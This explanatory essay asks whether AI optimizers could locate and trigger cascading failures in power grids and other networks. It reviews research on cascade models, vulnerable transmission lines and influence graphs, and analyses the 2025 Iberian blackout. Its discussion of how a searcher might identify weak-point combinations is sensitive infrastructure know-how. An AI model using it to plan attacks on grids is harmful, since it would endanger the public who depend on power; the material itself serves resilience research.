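# Could AI Find and Trigger Hidden Weak Points in Power, Financial and Supply Networks?

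## What a cascade is and what makes a network fragile

Power grids, financial markets and supply chains are networks that can run normally for years and then collapse after a disturbance that looked minor. Physicists, engineers and economists have studied such collapses for decades, and advances in AI now raise a practical question about them. An optimizer is a program that searches through many options for the one that scores highest on a chosen measure, which could be profit or damage. Could an advanced optimizer find the disturbance that brings a network down before the people responsible for the network do? The answer depends largely on how real networks are fragile and on what someone could do after finding such a disturbance.

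A network is a set of components that depend on one another, such as power lines that supply the same city, banks that lend to each other, or factories that need each other's parts. Each component carries a load, such as the power flowing through a line, and has a capacity, which is the most it can carry. Its threshold is the load at which it stops working. For a power line, threshold and capacity are roughly the same, because protective equipment disconnects an overloaded line before heat damages it. When a component fails, others usually take up its load, which moves them closer to their own thresholds. If some of them fail too, the rest have even more to carry. This is feedback, an effect that strengthens its own cause. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each failure puts more strain on the remaining components.

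Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades*, measure a cascade by counting the components that fail after the initial ones. They describe cascades as easy to picture but "extraordinarily difficult to predict". One reason is that electricity reroutes across the whole grid, so a power line can fail even when none of its neighbours has. Another is that lines tend to fail in groups. In some of their simulations of a regional grid, the variance of cascade size was almost 40 times what independent failures would produce. An engineer can therefore learn little about the largest cascades from the reliability of each line alone.

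Hidden fragility is a weakness that does not show in normal operation but that a small, specific disturbance can expose. *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems* (Crutchfield, 2020) argues that the process that creates such weaknesses also hides them. As people connect more components, parts that used to be independent begin to move together, and nobody can see this by inspecting one part. For example, Crutchfield argues that portfolio insurance, which investment firms adopted in the 1980s to limit their losses, amplified the stock market crash of October 1987. The essay offers a thesis with examples, and Crutchfield acknowledges that a list of technical conditions must hold before "more structured" implies "more fragile".

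### Four power lines

Suppose four identical lines together deliver 300 megawatts (MW) to a city, and each can carry up to 110 MW. Each normally carries 75 MW. If one line fails, the other three carry 100 MW each and the city keeps its power. If two fail, the remaining two would have to carry 150 MW each, which is above their limit, so both disconnect and the city loses power.

If demand grows to 340 MW, each line carries 85 MW, which is comfortably below its limit, and no gauge shows anything wrong. But if one line then fails, the other three must carry about 113 MW each and all of them fail, whereas at 300 MW the same fault was harmless.

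The system can survive the loss of one line only if demand is no higher than 330 MW, the most that the three remaining lines can carry. Before any loss, each line runs at 75% of its capacity when demand is 330 MW and at 75.2% when it is 331 MW, so an operator who watched only line loading would have no reason to notice that demand had passed the limit. Grid operators guard against this case with the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after the loss of any single major component. The rule does not require the grid to survive the loss of two lines, which would cause this system to fail at any demand above 220 MW.

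*Robustness of power systems under a democratic fiber bundle-like model* (Yağan, 2015) works out the general case. Each line starts with a load L and has a capacity of (1 + α)L, where the tolerance α is spare capacity as a share of the load. The surviving lines share the load of the failed ones equally. If all lines start with the same load and a share p of them fails, each survivor carries L/(1 − p), which stays within capacity as long as p is at most the critical share, α/(1 + α). For the four lines at 300 MW, α is about 0.47 and the critical share about 32%, so the system can lose one line but not two. At 340 MW, α falls to 0.29 and the critical share to 23%, so losing one line overloads the other three.

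When all lines carry equal loads, an initial loss below the critical share causes no further failures, while a loss above it brings down every line. Past disturbances that the system withstood are therefore a poor guide to what a slightly larger one would do. Yağan also proves that, for a given average load and tolerance, the critical share is highest when loads are equal. The four lines are therefore a favourable case in this respect.

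The model assumes that lines share load equally. This is a reasonable average, because a failure in one place shifts power flows far away, but it is crude, because the lines of a real grid take unequal shares. With four identical lines, a searcher only has to find a number. In a real grid, the searcher has to identify which combination of lines matters and at what level of demand, and the number of combinations grows very fast as lines are added.

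Operators may sometimes be able to watch for warning signs instead of searching for weak points. Crutchfield expects an approaching failure to have a signature, because disturbances pass more easily through a system that is about to change its behaviour. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, gives the simplest version. If a system returns to equilibrium at a rate κ, then as κ falls towards zero, the variance of its fluctuations and its recovery time both grow as 1/κ. An operator could measure that growth. The four lines give no such signal, however, and neither does a restaurant described in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), whose guests come partly because it is full. The owner can raise the price up to a certain point without losing anyone, but a slightly higher price empties the restaurant, and the guests do not come back when the owner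 undoes the increase. Where a system can fail without warning like this, somebody has to search for the threshold.

### Robust yet fragile, or always near the edge

There are two well-known explanations for why a network might end up close to the point where a small failure can cascade, and they have different consequences for anyone looking for weak points.

In the late 1990s the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed that good design itself makes a system fragile. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* describes a forest on a square grid of 32 by 32 sites, where a spark that hits a tree burns every tree connected to it. The forester knows where sparks usually land and wants to save as many trees as possible. The best plan is to set firebreaks close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. On average, trees still cover more than 90% of the sites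 after a spark. If the forest were planted at random at the same density, one connected mass of trees would stretch from edge to edge, and a single spark could destroy most of it.

The plan is vulnerable when conditions change, because it leaves large unbroken stands of trees where the forester expected no sparks. If sparks start to land evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. *Complexity and robustness* (2002) calls this behaviour "robust yet fragile" and treats the robustness and the fragility as inseparable. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) gives the example of the internet, whose servers cope with large swings in traffic but are highly sensitive to bugs in the network software. Carlson and Doyle also name the power grid, where the same connections and protective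 devices that contain most faults can turn a trivial one into a multibillion-dollar failure.

The physicist Per Bak, with Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld, had already given a different answer, self-organized criticality. They pictured a pile of sand that grows one grain at a time. Let R be the average number of other grains that a rolling grain dislodges. While R is below 1, avalanches die out, and Bouchaud gives their average size as 1/(1 − R), or two grains when R is 0.5 and a hundred when it is 0.99. At R = 1, the sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of an avalanche of size S falls off slowly, as S^(−3/2). Most avalanches are tiny, a few are enormous, and the grain that starts an enormous one is no different from the others. Above 1, a single grain can bring down the whole slope. The pile then flattens and begins to steepen again as it grows, so it keeps returning to the critical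 point, R = 1, without anyone tuning it.

*Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system blackouts* (2020) applies this to grids. Demand rises slowly over the years, engineers respond to failures by upgrading the system, and occasionally a fast cascade runs through it. In the four-line example, the rise from 300 to 340 MW corresponds to the slope getting steeper.

Both theories have implications for how well a search for weak points could succeed, though neither is about search. If Carlson and Doyle are right, weak points are built into the design and last as long as it does. They lie where the designers did not expect trouble, so a searcher who can work out what the designers planned for has a good idea where to look, which makes the problem close to ideal for an optimizer. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) argues that in a real system many self-interested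 players optimize their own parts and no single engineer optimizes the whole. If so, the people responsible for a network may know its weak points less well than the forester would, and an outsider with a good model starts at less of a disadvantage.

A sandpile is a worse target because which site is dangerous depends on the current positions of many grains, and every avalanche rearranges them. Shah (2025), in *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles*, studied how well an alarm can forecast large avalanches. One method switches the alarm off for a while after each large avalanche, because that avalanche has drained the sand. This gives a real advantage for a narrow strip of the pile, however big the pile is. Across the whole pile, the alarm catches only about one percentage point more of the large avalanches than an alarm that is on at random for the same share of the time. A method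 based on the total surplus of sand works in small piles but becomes useless as they grow.

Those forecasts use coarse data, but a search could use more detailed data. Someone who knew the position of every grain could simulate a drop on each site and note the worst result. Shah reports a conjecture that no method can find the final state faster than simulating the pile step by step. On this theory, a search can succeed, but it needs an almost complete and current picture of the network, and its result soon goes out of date.

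A power law alone doesn't settle whether a network is self-organized critical. North American blackouts have a power-law tail, as self-organized criticality predicts, but the optimized forest also produces power laws, and Carlson and Doyle warn against reading them as a sign of criticality. The evidence for markets is even weaker. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) calls it debatable whether markets are literally self-organized critical systems, and Bouchaud, who is sympathetic to the idea, concedes that it is supported more by narratives than by hard evidence.

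Simulations of a real grid are more informative. *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017) modelled the grid of the United States and southern Canada in 46 operating conditions from different years, seasons and levels of demand. For each condition, the study repeatedly simulated the loss of three lines and tracked what followed. On average, well under 1% of the lines were vulnerable, meaning that they tended to fail from overload during a cascade. These need not be the lines whose loss starts one. The vulnerable lines in different conditions overlapped considerably, and this concentration of weakness looks more like a planned forest than a sandpile. Yet a line was rarely vulnerable in every condition, and the same disturbance could do nothing in one condition and cause a large cascade in another. The most likely explanation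 is that a grid has lasting weak areas whose danger varies with demand. A search for weak points should therefore work well with current data and much less well with old data.

Defenders can make a network less fragile without finding its weak points before an attacker does. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) changed Carlson and Doyle's forest model so that the forester strongly avoids large losses instead of simply maximizing average yield. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.888, and fires that destroy the whole forest disappeared. Newman and his colleagues conjecture that the new plan would also hold up better against misplaced sparks and faulty firebreaks, because its largest stands are smaller. They note that the loss of yield could be larger in other models. Still, some of the fragility in Carlson and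 Doyle's forest comes from the forester's choice to maximize average yield. Spare capacity is hard to keep in practice because it costs money every day, and *Non-Equilibrium Economics* argues that competition keeps eroding it.

### Finding a weak point and triggering it

Finding a weak point, triggering it on purpose and triggering it by accident are separate tasks, though discussions of AI and infrastructure often treat them as one. Yağan's formula is the same whether an attacker removes the lines or they fail by chance, but the tasks differ in how much somebody has to know and be able to do.

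To find the weak point of the four lines, you need their capacities, the rule by which they share load and a little arithmetic. For a real network, you need a good model and a great deal of computing. A regulator and a saboteur would do the same calculation, which by itself harms nobody.

To trigger the weakness on purpose, someone must also make a line fail while demand is above 330 MW. That requires a means of acting on the network and the right timing, and an optimizer's skill at the calculation provides neither. The simulations by Yang and colleagues suggest that timing is a serious obstacle, since a disturbance that is disastrous in one condition may be harmless in another.

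A cascade can start by accident, without anyone knowing where the network is weak, as when a storm takes out one line on an evening when demand happens to be 340 MW. In an economy, the trigger can be a sensible decision. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* describes firms that cut their stocks or drop a supplier, each for good reasons, and together push the whole system into a crisis that none of them could have foreseen from its own position. The paper acknowledges that its argument rests on toy models. But if it is right, AI systems that trade or place orders in large numbers could cause a collapse even if none of them had searched for a way to do so.

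## How failures spread through a power grid

The four lines in the earlier example shared their load equally. In a real grid, power divides among all available routes according to the laws of physics, so the next line to fail may be far from the one that failed before it.

Suppose a power station delivers 300 MW to a city by two routes. One is a direct line, and the other is a detour through a distant substation, made up of two lines identical to the direct one. Each line can carry 250 MW. A line's reactance measures how strongly it opposes alternating current. The detour has twice the reactance of the direct route because its two lines run end to end, so it carries half as much power, 100 MW against 200 MW. If a tree brings down the direct line, all 300 MW moves to the detour. Both of its lines overload, and protective equipment disconnects one of them, leaving the city without power.

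A large grid has many more routes, but a cascade follows the same steps. When a line trips (disconnects), its power moves to parallel paths. Some lines on those paths may then exceed their limits, heat up and sag, and the most heavily overloaded ones usually trip first. Each trip changes the flows again. If enough lines trip, the grid splits into disconnected parts called islands. Generation and consumption must match in each island, so generators cut their output where there is too much power, and where there is too little, operators or automatic controls cut off customers, which is called load shedding. The cascade stops when no remaining line is overloaded. *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 to 20 minutes as the typical interval between successive rounds of outages, so operators sometimes have time to act.

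### The DC power-flow model

Most studies of overload cascades calculate the flows with a simplified equation, known as the DC model because it has the same form as the equations for direct current:

P_i = Σ_j (θ_i − θ_j) / X_ij

Here i is a node, meaning a substation or power plant, and P_i is the power generated there minus the power consumed there. The sum covers every node j connected to i by a line, and X_ij is the reactance of that line. The voltage angle θ_i measures how far the alternating voltage at node i runs ahead of a common reference. Each term in the sum is the flow on one line, and power flows from larger angles to smaller ones. In the example, suppose each line has a reactance of 1 and the angle at the power station is 200 larger than at the city, in units that give flows in megawatts. The direct line then carries 200/1 = 200 MW, and the detour, with a total reactance of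 2, carries 200/2 = 100 MW. Together they supply the 300 MW the city needs.

The equation is linear, so a computer can solve it quickly even for a very large grid. It also gives a fixed number for how much of a lost line's flow moves to any other line, which engineers call a line outage distribution factor. For the direct line and the detour, the factor is 1. These factors change each time another line is lost, so a simulation has to solve the equation again at every step. Researchers still simulate cascades this way, repeating a DC calculation after each outage, as in *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (2026).

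The model is fast because it leaves out much of the physics. It omits line resistance and assumes that every voltage has its normal magnitude, so it cannot reproduce a voltage collapse or a cascade driven by overvoltage, like the Iberian blackout of 2025. It also calculates only the settled flows after each failure, leaving out the generator oscillations that occur before the flows settle.

The model also treats protection equipment and operators crudely. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, give every line a relay that trips on overload, although many high-voltage lines have no such relay. They defend this rule as a stand-in for other ways overloaded lines fail, such as sagging into trees, which contributed to the North American blackout of August 2003. The model represents operators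 only as a fixed procedure for rebalancing supply and demand.

Yang and colleagues compared their DC-based simulations with 5,227 real cascades in western North America and found a similar distribution of sizes. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to how often cascades of a given size occur. The comparison is weaker evidence that the model correctly predicts which lines fail, because a model could get the sizes right and the lines wrong.

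### Where the vulnerable lines are

The same simulations of the United States and southern Canada covered 46 operating conditions from 2008 to 2013, including both high and low demand. In any one condition, well under 1% of the lines were vulnerable. Across all the conditions, Yang and colleagues found that 10.8% of links (a link is all the parallel lines between two sites) failed from overload at least once. About 2% of all links accounted for about 85% of the overload failures.

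For every line that failed from overload, almost four others went dead because those failures had cut them off from any supply. A map of the lines out after a blackout would therefore mostly show these secondary failures. Yang and colleagues recommend that grid owners use only past overload failures to decide which lines to upgrade. They also warn that adding capacity to vulnerable lines could make lines elsewhere vulnerable.

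The vulnerable lines tend to lie in the core of the network, which is what remains after repeatedly removing every node with only one line until there are none left. This removes all the dead-end branches. Lines on those branches almost never overloaded in the simulations, because they have no parallel path from which power could shift onto them. In the core, between 7% and 19% of lines were vulnerable, depending on how densely connected their surroundings were. The vulnerable lines in the densest parts failed most often, probably because they had the most parallel paths.

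Cascades that cut off at least 300 MW of demand tended to begin with failures that were close to each other and to a vulnerable line. Cascades often travelled a long way, but the lines they overloaded were mostly in the region where the first failures occurred. Planners who know the vulnerable lines can therefore narrow down the contingencies they need to study, and so could anyone else with the same data. But Yang and colleagues obtained their data from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission under a non-disclosure agreement.

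A list of vulnerable lines is still not enough to predict the size of a cascade, because lines tend to fail in groups. If each of ten lines fails in one cascade out of ten, an average of one line fails per cascade, whether or not the failures are linked. But all ten fail together in one cascade out of ten if they always fail as a group, and in only one out of ten billion if they fail independently.

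Yang and colleagues call a group of lines co-susceptible if, when at least one fails, clearly more of them fail than chance would predict. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so they start with pairs. Their algorithm connects two lines if their failures are strongly correlated, finds sets in which every line is connected to every other, and merges sets that have enough connections between them. In simulations of the Texas grid under 24 conditions, it found 171 groups. More lines belonged to such groups when demand was high.

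They then built a statistical model that contains only each line's probability of failure and the correlations within groups. The cascade sizes it produced were statistically indistinguishable from the simulated ones in 21 of the 24 conditions. The three exceptions all had high demand, which is when large cascades are most likely. Yang and colleagues think the model fails there because it includes only correlations between pairs of lines. They do not explain why the groups exist.

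### Graphs of what fails after what

On July 2, 1996, a blackout spread across the western United States, and at several points the next failure was hundreds of kilometres from the previous one. On a map of the grid, such a sequence looks like a series of random jumps. *Cascading Power Outages Propagate Locally in an Influence Graph* (Hines, Dobson and Rezaei, 2015) instead represents the grid as an influence graph, in which each node is a power line and an arrow runs from one line to another if the second tends to fail soon after the first. Two lines at opposite ends of a country can therefore be neighbours in the graph.

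*A Markovian influence graph formed from utility line outage data* (Zhou, Dobson and colleagues, 2019) shows how to build an influence graph from four invented cascades in a grid with three lines. In the first, line 1 fails, then line 3, then line 2. In the second, line 2 fails, and then lines 1 and 3 fail together. In the third, line 3 fails and then line 1. In the fourth, only line 1 fails. Line 1 fails on its own three times. Line 3 fails next in one of those cases and the cascade stops in the other two, so the arrow from line 1 to line 3 has a probability of 1/3, and the probability that the cascade stops is 2/3. The simultaneous failure of lines 1 and 3 gets its own node because there is no way to tell which of the two caused any failure that followed.

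They then applied the method to 14 years of outage records from a large North American utility with 614 lines. The longer a cascade lasted, the more likely it was to continue, which is the feedback described in the previous section. Of the 6,687 cascades, only 13% went past the first round of outages, but 31% of those went past the second, and 73% of the cascades that reached a fifth round went on to a sixth.

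An influence graph also separates the lines that start cascades from the lines that keep them going. Zhou and colleagues listed the ten lines that failed most often as initial outages and the ten most involved in the later stages of large cascades. The lists shared no lines. Reducing the second group's probability of failing in response to other outages by up to 80% made cascades of ten or more rounds 45% less likely. The same change to ten randomly chosen lines made such cascades only 11% less likely on average.

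A small test grid in the 2015 study shows why the lines that trigger the largest cascades may not be the ones most worth reinforcing. The grid has six nodes and nine lines. If one particular line fails first, the expected total is about five failed lines, including the first. For every other line, it is below 2.3. But no other outage caused that line to fail in the simulations, so protecting it against overload would not shorten cascades that begin elsewhere. The most useful upgrades were to two other lines.

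Hines and colleagues also tested the method on a published model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers. The model satisfied the N-1 rule, so they simulated the loss of every pair, about 4.2 million in all. Only 3,170 pairs, fewer than one in a thousand, caused any further outage. They used these cascades to build an influence graph, doubled the capacity of the ten lines it ranked as most critical, and ran all the simulations again. Cascades of 50 or more outages became 94% less frequent. Upgrading the ten different lines chosen by an established ranking method helped much less. In the worst cases, the average loss of supply fell from 5,910 MW to 3,682 MW with the established method and to 1,324 MW with the influence graph.

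This is a stronger test of the upgrades than the one by Zhou and colleagues, who measured the benefit inside the influence graph itself. But their study has the advantage of using real outages, while the Polish cascades came from a simulator that uses the simplified DC model.

Both influence graphs are built from recorded or simulated cascades, so they contain little information about other sequences of failures. This is a serious limitation for finding hidden weak points, because the most dangerous sequence may be one that nobody has recorded or simulated. Influence graphs are therefore better suited to containing cascades than to finding an unknown trigger. The graph for the Polish grid also did not reproduce the frequency of the very longest cascades, and Zhou and colleagues had to treat the grid they studied as unchanged for 14 years.

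### What a map of the grid can show

Early network scientists tried to find the weak points of grids from the wiring alone. They ranked nodes by degree (the number of links a node has) or betweenness (the number of shortest paths that pass through it), then removed the top-ranked nodes to see how the network broke apart. *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013) notes that these wiring-based, or topological, models require much less data than physical ones, and that the most accurate physical models are often impractical for large systems.

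Two studies of the US grid reached opposite conclusions. Réka Albert and colleagues reported in 2004 that attacks on heavily loaded nodes cause disproportionate damage. In 2009, Jian-Wei Wang and Li-Li Rong argued that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could be more harmful, and their paper attracted attention from the US government and the press. In many topological models of cascades, a failed node passes its load to its nearest neighbours. Hines and colleagues give a small example in which electricity would take a completely different route, and one of those neighbours would carry no power.

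To see how much this matters, Hines and colleagues compared two topological measures with a DC simulation of cascades. They used a standard 300-node test case and 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, with the locations deleted from the data. In each network they removed up to ten nodes, either at random or in order of degree, betweenness or the amount of power carried. After each removal they calculated the average distance between nodes, the loss of connections to generators, and the size of the resulting blackout.

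By all three measures, removing a chosen set of nodes did more damage on average than removing a random one, but the worst set depended on the measure. It was the nodes with high betweenness for average distance, the nodes with high degree for lost connections, and the nodes that carry the most power for blackout size. The measures matched even less closely in individual cases. The correlation between lost connections and blackout size was 0.48 overall and only 0.14 when nodes were removed in order of betweenness. Many disturbances that cut less than 10% of the connections to generators caused very large blackouts.

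The simulations also contradict Wang and Rong. Removing the ten nodes that carried the least power caused an average blackout of 5%, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 72% for the ten that carried the most. Wang and Rong defined load differently, so the simulations did not exactly repeat their study. The DC model is only an approximation, but unlike the topological models, it includes the physical law that determines where the power goes.

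Wiring still seems to be a fair guide to which type of network is more fragile, though a poor one to what a particular failure will do. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, simulated random failures in five types of network, once with a simple model in which failures spread to neighbours and once with power flows. The order from most to least robust was almost the same in both models. Researchers also continue to use measures based on wiring. Henry, Pradhan and Choukir (2026), in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph*, rank the lines of a grid by betweenness to identify those likely to carry a cascade. *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems* (2026) combines wiring with power flows. It uses line outage distribution factors to decide which failures can plausibly follow which,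 and adds measures of each line's position in the network.

A map alone is not enough to find a power grid's hidden weak points. In the earlier example of a city with a direct line and a detour, losing the direct line is harmless if the city needs 240 MW, because the detour can carry all of it. If the city needs 300 MW, the same loss causes a blackout, but the map is identical. An outsider with a map can set aside the dead-end branches and guess that large, well-connected substations matter, but grid operators already know that. To find a hidden combination of lines, the outsider would also need the reactances, the line limits, and the pattern of generation and demand at a particular time. Grid operators have this information, which gives them a real advantage in any search.

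### Networks that depend on each other

Power grids need communication networks for control, and those networks need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this mutual dependence with two random networks in which every node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and the node belongs to the main connected part of its own network.

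When some nodes are removed from A, their partners in B fail. This breaks B into pieces, and the nodes no longer connected to its main part also fail. Their partners in A then fail, which breaks up A further, and so on until the damage stops spreading or nothing is left.

A single random network keeps a main connected part as long as its nodes have more than one link on average, while two interdependent networks need about 2.45. With an average of four links, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes at random before its main part disappears, but an interdependent pair can lose only about 39%. The main part of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing, whereas the pair collapses abruptly, with about 31% of its nodes still working just before the threshold and none just beyond it. Highly connected nodes make a single network robust to random failures, but they protect an interdependent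 pair much less, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

These results suggest that engineers should avoid connecting infrastructures to each other. Korkali and colleagues object that the model behind the results includes the harm from a connection but omits the benefit. A control centre that receives measurements from the grid can reduce generation or demand before an overloaded line trips. Korkali and colleagues connected a model of the Polish grid to a communication network, disabled 5% of the nodes at random, and tried three assumptions about how failures pass between the two.

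In the first version, the communication equipment has reliable batteries and survives a power failure. In the second, the equipment may fail where customers lose power. In both versions, the grid became steadily more robust as more of its nodes were connected. In the third, losing a communication node immediately disables the generators and customers at the matching grid node. More connections made the grid less robust in this version, but Korkali and colleagues consider it unrealistic because industry design standards aim to prevent such dependence. *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks* (Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay, 2014) also concludes that power-flow equations are essential for studying such systems.

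The disagreement is therefore mostly about engineering. Connecting a control system to the grid is usually worth the risk if the grid can keep running when the control system fails. Otherwise, something like the sudden collapse in Buldyrev's model becomes possible. A grid designed to survive such a failure might not do so if, for example, the backup batteries do not work, and normal operation would not reveal the problem. Both studies also removed nodes at random, so neither shows how a connected system would respond to a carefully chosen disturbance.

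Water systems also depend on power, because their pumps need electricity. *Cascading failure propagation and perfect storms in interdependent infrastructures* (Hoff, Sparks and colleagues, 2025) reports 120,000 simulations of synthetic power and water networks for the city of Phoenix. Each began with outages of transmission lines, and the software recalculated the flows of electricity and water as failures spread. In 89% of the simulations, the failures reached neither the substations nor the water system. In 96%, the water system had no outages. But about 3.7% ended in a large cascade across both networks, which means that failures that reached the water system usually led to a large cascade. The networks are synthetic, so these percentages are not estimates of the risk to the real city. They do show that a planner who tested only a handful of scenarios could easily miss a few thousand disastrous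 cases among more than a hundred thousand harmless ones.

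## The 2025 Iberian blackout and what routine checks missed

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The cascade spread through high voltage rather than overloaded lines, and the grid had passed the routine test that operators rely on to rule out such collapses. The most authoritative account comes from a 49-member expert panel set up on 12 May 2025 by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. The panel published a factual report on 3 October 2025 and a final report on 20 March 2026 (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026).

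### How operators apply the N-1 rule

To apply the N-1 rule, operators keep a computer model of the grid and a list of contingencies, most of them the loss of one line, transformer or power plant. The software simulates each contingency separately, calculates the flows and voltages after the grid has settled, and compares them with the limits. If any contingency would break a limit, operators have to adjust the grid in advance, for example by starting a power plant closer to the customers.

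Operators run the check on forecasts the day before and on live measurements during the day. Control rooms typically repeat the live version every 5 or 10 minutes, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI is a US research institute, and two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) mentions programs that go further. Some calculate how far a grid is from voltage collapse. Others simulate what happens in the moments after a failure, though they cover only a few possible failures.

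The result of an N-1 check also depends on what operators know about conditions that day. On 24 July 2021, a wildfire broke out near two parallel high-voltage lines in southern France. ENTSO-E's *CE SA Separation on 24 July 2021 Technical Report* says that nobody had told the French grid operator about the fire, so its N-1 check did not account for it. The ordinary check removes the lines one at a time, but a fire can disable both at once. Spain and Portugal were cut off from the rest of the European grid that afternoon.

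### Reactive power and overvoltage

In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current rise and fall 50 times a second. In an electric heater they peak together, and all the power becomes heat. In equipment with large coils or capacitors they peak at different moments, so some of the power flows into the equipment and back out in every cycle. Engineers call this reactive power and measure it in megavars (Mvar). By convention, coils absorb it and capacitors produce it. Voltage rises where a grid has too much reactive power and falls where it has too little.

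A long power line acts as both a capacitor and a coil, and the coil effect grows with the current. A heavily loaded line therefore absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it, so high voltage is most common when the transmission grid carries little power. Sunny days are a typical case because local solar panels meet much of the demand, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

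High voltage can damage equipment, so relays disconnect a power plant when the voltage passes a set threshold. If the plant was absorbing reactive power, disconnecting it raises the voltage at all the other plants.

Suppose four solar plants each absorb enough reactive power to lower the voltage by 3 kilovolts (kV). The voltage is 432 kV and the permitted maximum is 435 kV. Three of the plants are set to disconnect at 436, 438 and 440 kV. The fourth should also disconnect at 440 kV, but someone has set its relay to 434 kV by mistake. An N-1 check removes one plant at a time and calculates a voltage of 435 kV each time, so the grid passes as secure. Then the plant with the 436 kV threshold fails. The voltage rises to 435 kV, which disconnects the plant with the wrong setting. Losing that plant raises the voltage to 438 kV, which disconnects the third plant. The voltage then reaches 441 kV,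 which disconnects the last. With the correct setting, the first failure would not have disconnected any other plant.

### The last half hour

Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW on the morning of 28 April, and voltages had been unusually variable since about nine o'clock. Two oscillations followed, in which power surged back and forth between generators in different places. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, at 0.63 cycles per second, and the panel traced it to power converters in southern Spain. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, the generators of Spain and Portugal swung against those in the rest of Europe about once every five seconds. The flow between Spain and France varied by 1,480 MW from peak to peak (Rouco, 2026, *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*).

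Operators responded by cutting exports to France, reconnecting lines inside Spain and switching a direct-current link with France to a fixed flow. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) says these measures successfully reduced the oscillations but raised the voltage. Lightly loaded lines push voltage up. Cutting exports reduced the load on the lines, and reconnecting lines reduced it further by spreading the same power over more of them. Still, at 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the main grid was below 420 kV, well within Spanish limits.

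During the next minute, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW for unknown reasons, and the net demand of local networks grew by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems switched off. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed summary of the 472-page final report, describes the voltage climbing throughout. Then the large disconnections began:

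| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and the grid loses 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism: their generators no longer turn in step with those in the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

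The direct-current link to France failed a few seconds later, and the whole system collapsed. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW. Operators restored the Portuguese transmission grid shortly after midnight and the Spanish one at about four in the morning. Nobody seems to have triggered the collapse on purpose. The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage report says* reported that Damian Cortinas, the chair of ENTSO-E's board, said nothing in the panel's findings pointed to a cyber-attack.

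### Why the voltage ran away

The panel found several causes that reinforced each other, including a very narrow safety margin for voltage. Most of continental Europe keeps its main grid between 380 and 420 kV, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV. Power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The highest permitted voltage was therefore 5 kV below the level at which some plants could disconnect, and equal to that level for others.

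Most renewable plants did nothing to hold the voltage down when it rose. They ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power was always the same proportion of their output. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant that generates 100 MW absorbs about 20 Mvar, and if it cuts its output to 50 MW it absorbs only 10, regardless of the voltage. At that setting, the 500 MW reduction after 12:32 would have removed about 100 Mvar of absorption just when the grid needed more. According to EPRI, operators of almost all other grids with a lot of wind and solar power gave up this practice ten to twenty years ago. The Spanish plants could control voltage, according to UKERC, but the rules did not require it. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had noticed the gap and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules.

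The job therefore fell to conventional plants, but only 11 large thermal units were running at 12:30, the lowest number of the year. A plant met the Spanish rules if it delivered the required reactive power in 75% of the five-minute samples in each hour. The rules did not specify how quickly it had to react to a change in voltage, and a plant that fell short paid no penalty. The panel found that several large generators missed even the 75% target.

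Operators also had shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power when connected to the grid. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage, and could only reconnect them manually. *The Race between Protection and Control* notes the final report's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

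Finally, some plants disconnected when they should have stayed on. Some relays had thresholds below the legal minimum, and others acted instantly, without the delay that would let a brief spike pass. At least ten disconnections broke the requirements, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. The first large trip, near Granada, may have had a different cause. EPRI's engineers think the voltage on the main grid was still within limits but was changing too fast for the transformer to adjust, which left the voltage too high on the plants' side. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the later trips. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the cascade was due to wrong settings.

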